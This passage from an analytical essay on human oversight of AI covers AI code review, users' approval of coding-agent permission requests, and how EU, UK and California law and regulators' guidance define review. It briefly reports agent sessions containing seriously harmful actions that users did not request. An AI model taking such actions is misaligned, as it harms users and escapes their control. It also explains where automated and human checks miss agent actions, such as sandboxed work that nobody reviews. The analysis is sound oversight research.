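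The share of comments that lead to a change also doesn't measure how many comments are right. An author may change sound code to satisfy a mistaken comment, or dismiss a correct one. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs. Several times she had dismissed a comment on her own code and found only after an hour's work that the AI was right. She also said that developers were starting to rely on the AI review as proof that code was safe, though she didn't think the problem was widespread yet.

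The reviewer and the writer are the same model, so they may share blind spots. Authors acted on 46 per cent of the reviewer's comments on Codex's changes and 53 per cent of its comments on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on AI-written code as on human-written code. But the rates would be much the same if the reviewer missed half the faults in Codex's work and commented sensibly on the rest.

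OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes an internal product for which AI agents do almost all the reviewing, and people may review changes but don't have to. The trials of AI help described earlier had mixed results even with a person making the final decision. Only systemic oversight is left when no person makes that decision.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

An AI agent works on a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, running commands and visiting websites. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command that could do damage. In Baum and Laux's terms, each request is a gate, and the user's ability to interrupt the agent while it works is a switch.

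Users nearly always approve an agent's requests for permission. The acceptance rate was 93 per cent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97 per cent in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. The rate alone can't establish that, for the same reason that caseworkers' override rates couldn't. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agent. Of these, 720 would have needed a user's permission, and an automated reviewer refused 7 of the 720. If the reviewer was right each time, a perfectly attentive user would have approved 99 per cent of the requests.

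Planted errors provide much better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated checker, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
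|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands the checker blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first misses, and the testers did worst on those commands. Together, the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the checker alone.

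The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused ordinary commands, so it isn't clear whether they became worse at recognising danger or more reluctant to object.

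Anthropic published these results while announcing that the checker would replace permission requests by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of theirs. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably do better, but would have to do several times better to match the checker. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

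Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the figures exclude sessions that the system didn't flag.

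### Experience and interruptions

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Other users write rules that allow whole classes of command without a prompt. The 97 per cent approval rate therefore covers only the requests that users still chose to see.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how users' oversight of Claude Code changes with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 or more sessions. The interruption rate also rose, from 5 per cent among users with about ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the same pattern, with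 experienced users stepping in when something seems unusual.

Experienced users may have learned where to direct their attention. But part of the rise in interruptions would happen without such learning, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. People who continue for 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after ten.

An interruption also has to come in time, and few people watch a screen for as long as Claude Code's longest stretches of work. Those grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stretch lasted 45 seconds.

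### One command, the plan or the result

Suppose the practice manager asks an agent to free up disk space by moving old letters to an archive. The agent copies the letters, checks that the archive exists and asks permission to delete the originals. The manager approves each command, and each is a reasonable step. But the copying program skipped every letter with an accented name in its title, so deleting the originals destroys the only copies of those letters.

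The delete command looks the same whether or not the copying worked, so the manager can't catch the error by reading the command carefully. The manager would have to check the archive instead, by comparing the number of letters in it with the number in the original folder.

| Object of review | Possible standard | What a careful user could catch | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command | Is it safe, and does it fit my request? | Deleting the wrong folder | Harm from several commands together, or from a script whose contents she can't see |
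| The plan | Are these the steps I want? | A misunderstood request | Steps that go wrong or depart from the plan |
| The result | Does it meet the request? | Missing letters | Damage elsewhere, or damage nobody can undo |

Users seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of the requests. This doesn't prove that they review plans better. A user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently, whereas a permission request mostly concerns whether to allow one action. Still, a plan shows her the purpose of the work, which she needs to know to judge whether a step belongs in it.

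Risk also builds up over a long task when users review commands one at a time. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and a task involves 200 requests. The chance of at least one dangerous request is about 18 per cent. A user who catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, reduces the chance that at least one gets through only to about 16 per cent. A user who caught 89 per cent would reduce it to about 2 per cent.

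Some actions never produce a request for approval. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions took place inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. Trębacz and colleagues note that their automated reviewer checks only requests to act outside it. An agent could write the faulty letter-download code entirely inside the sandbox without anyone having to approve a command. The fault would then have to be caught in code review, but nearly a third of changes at the company He and colleagues studied no longer had a human reviewer.

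The practice could have the manager approve the plan, limit permission requests to irreversible actions, and count the archived letters before deleting the originals. She would see far fewer requests and have something specific to check for each one. Fewer requests might also keep her more alert, but Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in six even early in their sessions. Counting the letters would therefore probably protect the practice better than relying on her alertness.

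## What laws and official guidance ask of the reviewer

The practice manager could choose to count the archived letters, but many other organisations have human review because a law requires it or a regulator expects it. What their reviewers do therefore depends partly on what the rule requires. A useful rule would specify what the reviewer checks and against what standard, give her enough time and authority, and require someone to test whether her review works.

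### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many of the systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The developer must make all this possible "as appropriate and proportionate".

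Article 14 therefore gives the overseer authority but no standard to check against. A recruiter who oversees hiring software must look out for anomalies, but the article gives her no way to judge whether a shortlist with three women out of ten is anomalous. It also doesn't limit how many shortlists her employer can ask her to approve in an hour.

An on-screen warning might be enough to formally meet the requirement that the reviewer be aware of automation bias. But Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

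Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from camera footage. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This part of the article comes closest to defining a check, since reviewers examine a single match and presumably judge whether the system has identified the right person.

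How much the second reviewer adds depends on what "separately" means. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence, where the second confirms or challenges the first one's decision, from reviewers who work in parallel without knowing each other's verdict. Suppose each reviewer alone would reject 60 per cent of false matches. If they judge independently, 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, compared with 40 per cent if the second always agrees with the first. Article 14 doesn't expressly require the second reviewer to work without knowing the first one's verdict. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are obvious uses for the technology.

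Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their designers change them significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient knowledge of AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge.

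The delay arose partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications that developers can follow. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and its public consultation ran from August to 7 October 2026. StandICT.eu's summary of the draft, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes it as mainly for organisations that supply AI systems and not specific to any sector. A recruiter or a radiologist is therefore unlikely to learn from it which outputs to reject.

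CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, have also allowed AI standards to skip the usual final vote if the consultation result is positive. Any comments are then left for the next version. If the oversight standard skips the vote, its first edition could still contain a weakness that someone pointed out during the consultation.

### Data protection law in the EU, the UK and California

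With several exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The restriction depends on whether a person took part in the decision, but the article doesn't specify what that person must do. Green points out that, on a literal reading, an organisation could avoid the restriction by having somebody rubber-stamp each decision. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture".

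The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies credit scores to lenders, argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant credit. A bank employee's signature therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites the case as linking human intervention to fairness.

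However, "draws strongly" describes how much a score influences a decision, not how well anyone checked the score. European and British guidance has a similar problem. Green notes that this guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. But agreement is as poor a measure of checking as the override rate. An office could pass that test by telling staff to disagree more often, which might well make its decisions worse.

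Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't list the steps a reviewer must take, but ministers can make regulations about what does and doesn't count as meaningful.

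California's privacy regulations are more specific. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs, must follow rules on notice and opting out. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

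The second requirement is valuable because it excludes a reviewer who reads only the output, but it doesn't ensure that the other information is independent of the output. In the bisoprolol case, a doctor who compared the letter with the faulty medical record could argue that she had met all three requirements. A business also has an incentive to interpret the requirements loosely, since meeting them exempts it from the rules.

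### Guidance that asks for measurements

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, sets out its expectations in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit. Organisations should document their testing criteria, sampling method and size, target accuracy and error tolerance. They should log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. Reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior managers.

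The ICO leaves the sample size and the error tolerance to the organisation, but a small sample can make a poor process look safe. Suppose an office will tolerate errors in at most 2 per cent of its approved decisions. If the true rate is exactly 2 per cent, a random sample of *n* decisions contains no errors with probability 0.98^*n*. For 50 decisions, that is 36 per cent, so an error-free sample of 50 is weak evidence that the rate is below the limit. The office would have to check 149 decisions to bring that probability below 5 per cent.

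The toolkit is less clear about whose accuracy the office should measure. Its targets could apply to the AI system alone, which would reveal little about the reviewers. One optional exercise, a form of mystery shopping, does test reviewers. Testers supply deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. The ICO also recognises that reviewers can introduce errors, and wants organisations to have a way to reconsider and overturn reviewers' decisions.

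The EDPS's 2025 paper describes twelve mistaken assumptions that organisations make about human oversight: two about the technology, seven about how people and systems interact, and three about how people behave. They include the assumptions that a system will hand over control when it meets a case it can't handle, that reviewers have the authority to decide, and that reviewers know what to do.

The paper illustrates the assumption about authority with England's school exams in 2020. An algorithm gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many approved them without proper review because their targets rewarded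 the number issued.

The EDPS also comes close to asking for a reference standard. Where a decision has no clear ground truth, it wants organisations to give reviewers criteria for judging whether the decision is good. It recognises that the time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the same photograph shows a traffic offence. The EDPS doesn't present its advice as an interpretation of the law, so an organisation that ignores it hasn't necessarily broken any rule.

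| Rule or guidance | Object of review | Reference standard | Time allowed | Reviewer's authority | Test of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's operation and output | None, only the kinds of risk to reduce | None | Can override or stop the system | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision about a person | None | None | Not in the article, but in guidance | None |
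| UK law since 2025 | A significant decision about a person | None | None | Not stated | None beyond "meaningful" |
| California's regulations | The output and other relevant information | None | None | Can make or change the decision | None |
| ICO toolkit | AI decisions and outputs | The organisation writes the criteria | Appropriate time and a manageable caseload | Can challenge decisions | Samples, accuracy targets and tolerances |
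| EDPS paper | The system's decisions | Criteria where there is no clear ground truth | Sufficient for the task | Can override without fear of reprisal | Regular external audits |

None of the four laws in the table specifies a standard, a minimum review time or a test of whether the reviewer catches errors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review can remain nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. An organisation could comply with most of these laws even if its reviewers lacked time and evidence.

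### Green's case for institutional oversight

Similar gaps appear in the 41 older policies that Green surveyed. Of these, 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised that staff must keep their discretion, and 7 asked for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defined "meaningful" precisely, and no policy in the survey required anyone to test how well people worked with an algorithm before an agency adopted it.

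Green's first criticism is that people usually can't do what these policies expect. Green cites cases where the power to override an algorithm made matters worse. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be right about three times as often as they were.

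Green's second criticism is that promising human review makes a bad system easier to justify. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult risk scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the scores are supposed to improve sentences, which they can't do without changing some of them.

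Review can also shift blame to the people with the least control over the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the leaders who chose to use the system were more responsible than the officers who followed it.

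He proposes moving from oversight by individual reviewers to *institutional oversight*, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm. If a decision needs a lot of individual judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little judgment and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can make most of the decisions. In other cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would test how well people decide with the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it, and keep monitoring the results afterwards.

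In the second stage, the public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process. Since 2018, city departments have had to publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This proposal's main strength is that it puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the system. A claimant who has wrongly lost her benefits can't show that the reviewer was ineffective. But a trial may not resemble the real job. Allegheny's call screeners used what callers told them to help catch wrong scores, and a trial with short written cases could have left that information out. Public approval is also hard to extend to private employers, who don't answer to a city council.

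### Designing review around distrust

To improve oversight, Johann Laux proposes starting from the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased or mistaken. The EDPS summarises his approach, "institutionalised distrust", as six principles. Organisations should justify their use of a system, rotate overseers or limit their terms, and have several people make oversight decisions together. They should also keep each oversight body's powers narrow, let affected people go to court, and be open about how oversight works, including the results of any tests.

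Laux and Green agree more than it first appears, since both want organisations to justify their systems publicly with evidence, but Laux puts more emphasis on the overseers' independence. Rotation could stop an auditor from becoming too close to a company she inspects, but it replaces experienced people with newcomers. None of Laux's six principles directly supplies a reference standard, so a panel of independent, well-supervised doctors could still disagree about what makes a referral letter wrong.

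### Should the law name the standard?

Lawmakers have a good reason to leave the standard open. The AI Act covers both exam marking and medical devices, and no single definition of a wrong output would suit both. Professions already have their own standards and can revise them faster than a parliament can amend a law. Green accepts that a legal standard can reasonably depend on context, and the EDPS states that no single model of oversight fits every case.

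This argument works better for radiologists, who have diagnostic criteria, than for the Polish caseworkers, who had no independent standard for assigning profiles. If the law leaves the standard to a profession that has none, the software's developer or the office manager will probably set it.

The law could require every organisation to write down its review standard without prescribing the content in detail, much as the IAASB requires accountants to have suitable criteria. A hospital and a job centre would choose different standards, but each would have to state what its reviewers check, how much time they need and what test it will use. The ICO toolkit shows that a regulator can ask for much of this without specifying the answers.

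An organisation could still choose an easy standard, such as whether a letter matches the record. But if it wrote the standard down, a regulator or an affected person could at least object to it, and the organisation could not respond to a failure by inventing a standard that matched whatever its reviewers had done.

### Testing whether an organisation complies

Regulators also need to check whether oversight meets the law's requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. In the first, an auditor might use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but a clerk who signs refusal letters without opening the files could pass on every item.

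The alternative is to watch overseers at work, or give them cases with known errors, and measure whether they detect the errors and correct them properly. This gives much better evidence, but it takes time and expertise. If ten doctors each reviewed 100 test letters at six minutes a letter, the test would take 100 hours, as long as the family practice needs to review a month's letters. The practice might have to repeat the test whenever the software or the staff changed, and the result might not apply to another practice.

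Some requirements, such as fairness, are also hard to test, however much is spent on testing, because they have conflicting definitions. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Small businesses would struggle to know whether they had done enough, which might discourage them from using AI at all.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with performance tests, for example by testing performance when the checklist result is unclear. That would save money, but it would miss the clerk, because her checklist looks perfect. A regulator could instead choose organisations for performance tests at random and test those with the most dangerous systems more often. Developers could share the cost by testing their review screens on typical users before selling the software. Each buyer would then need only a smaller test with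 its own staff and cases.
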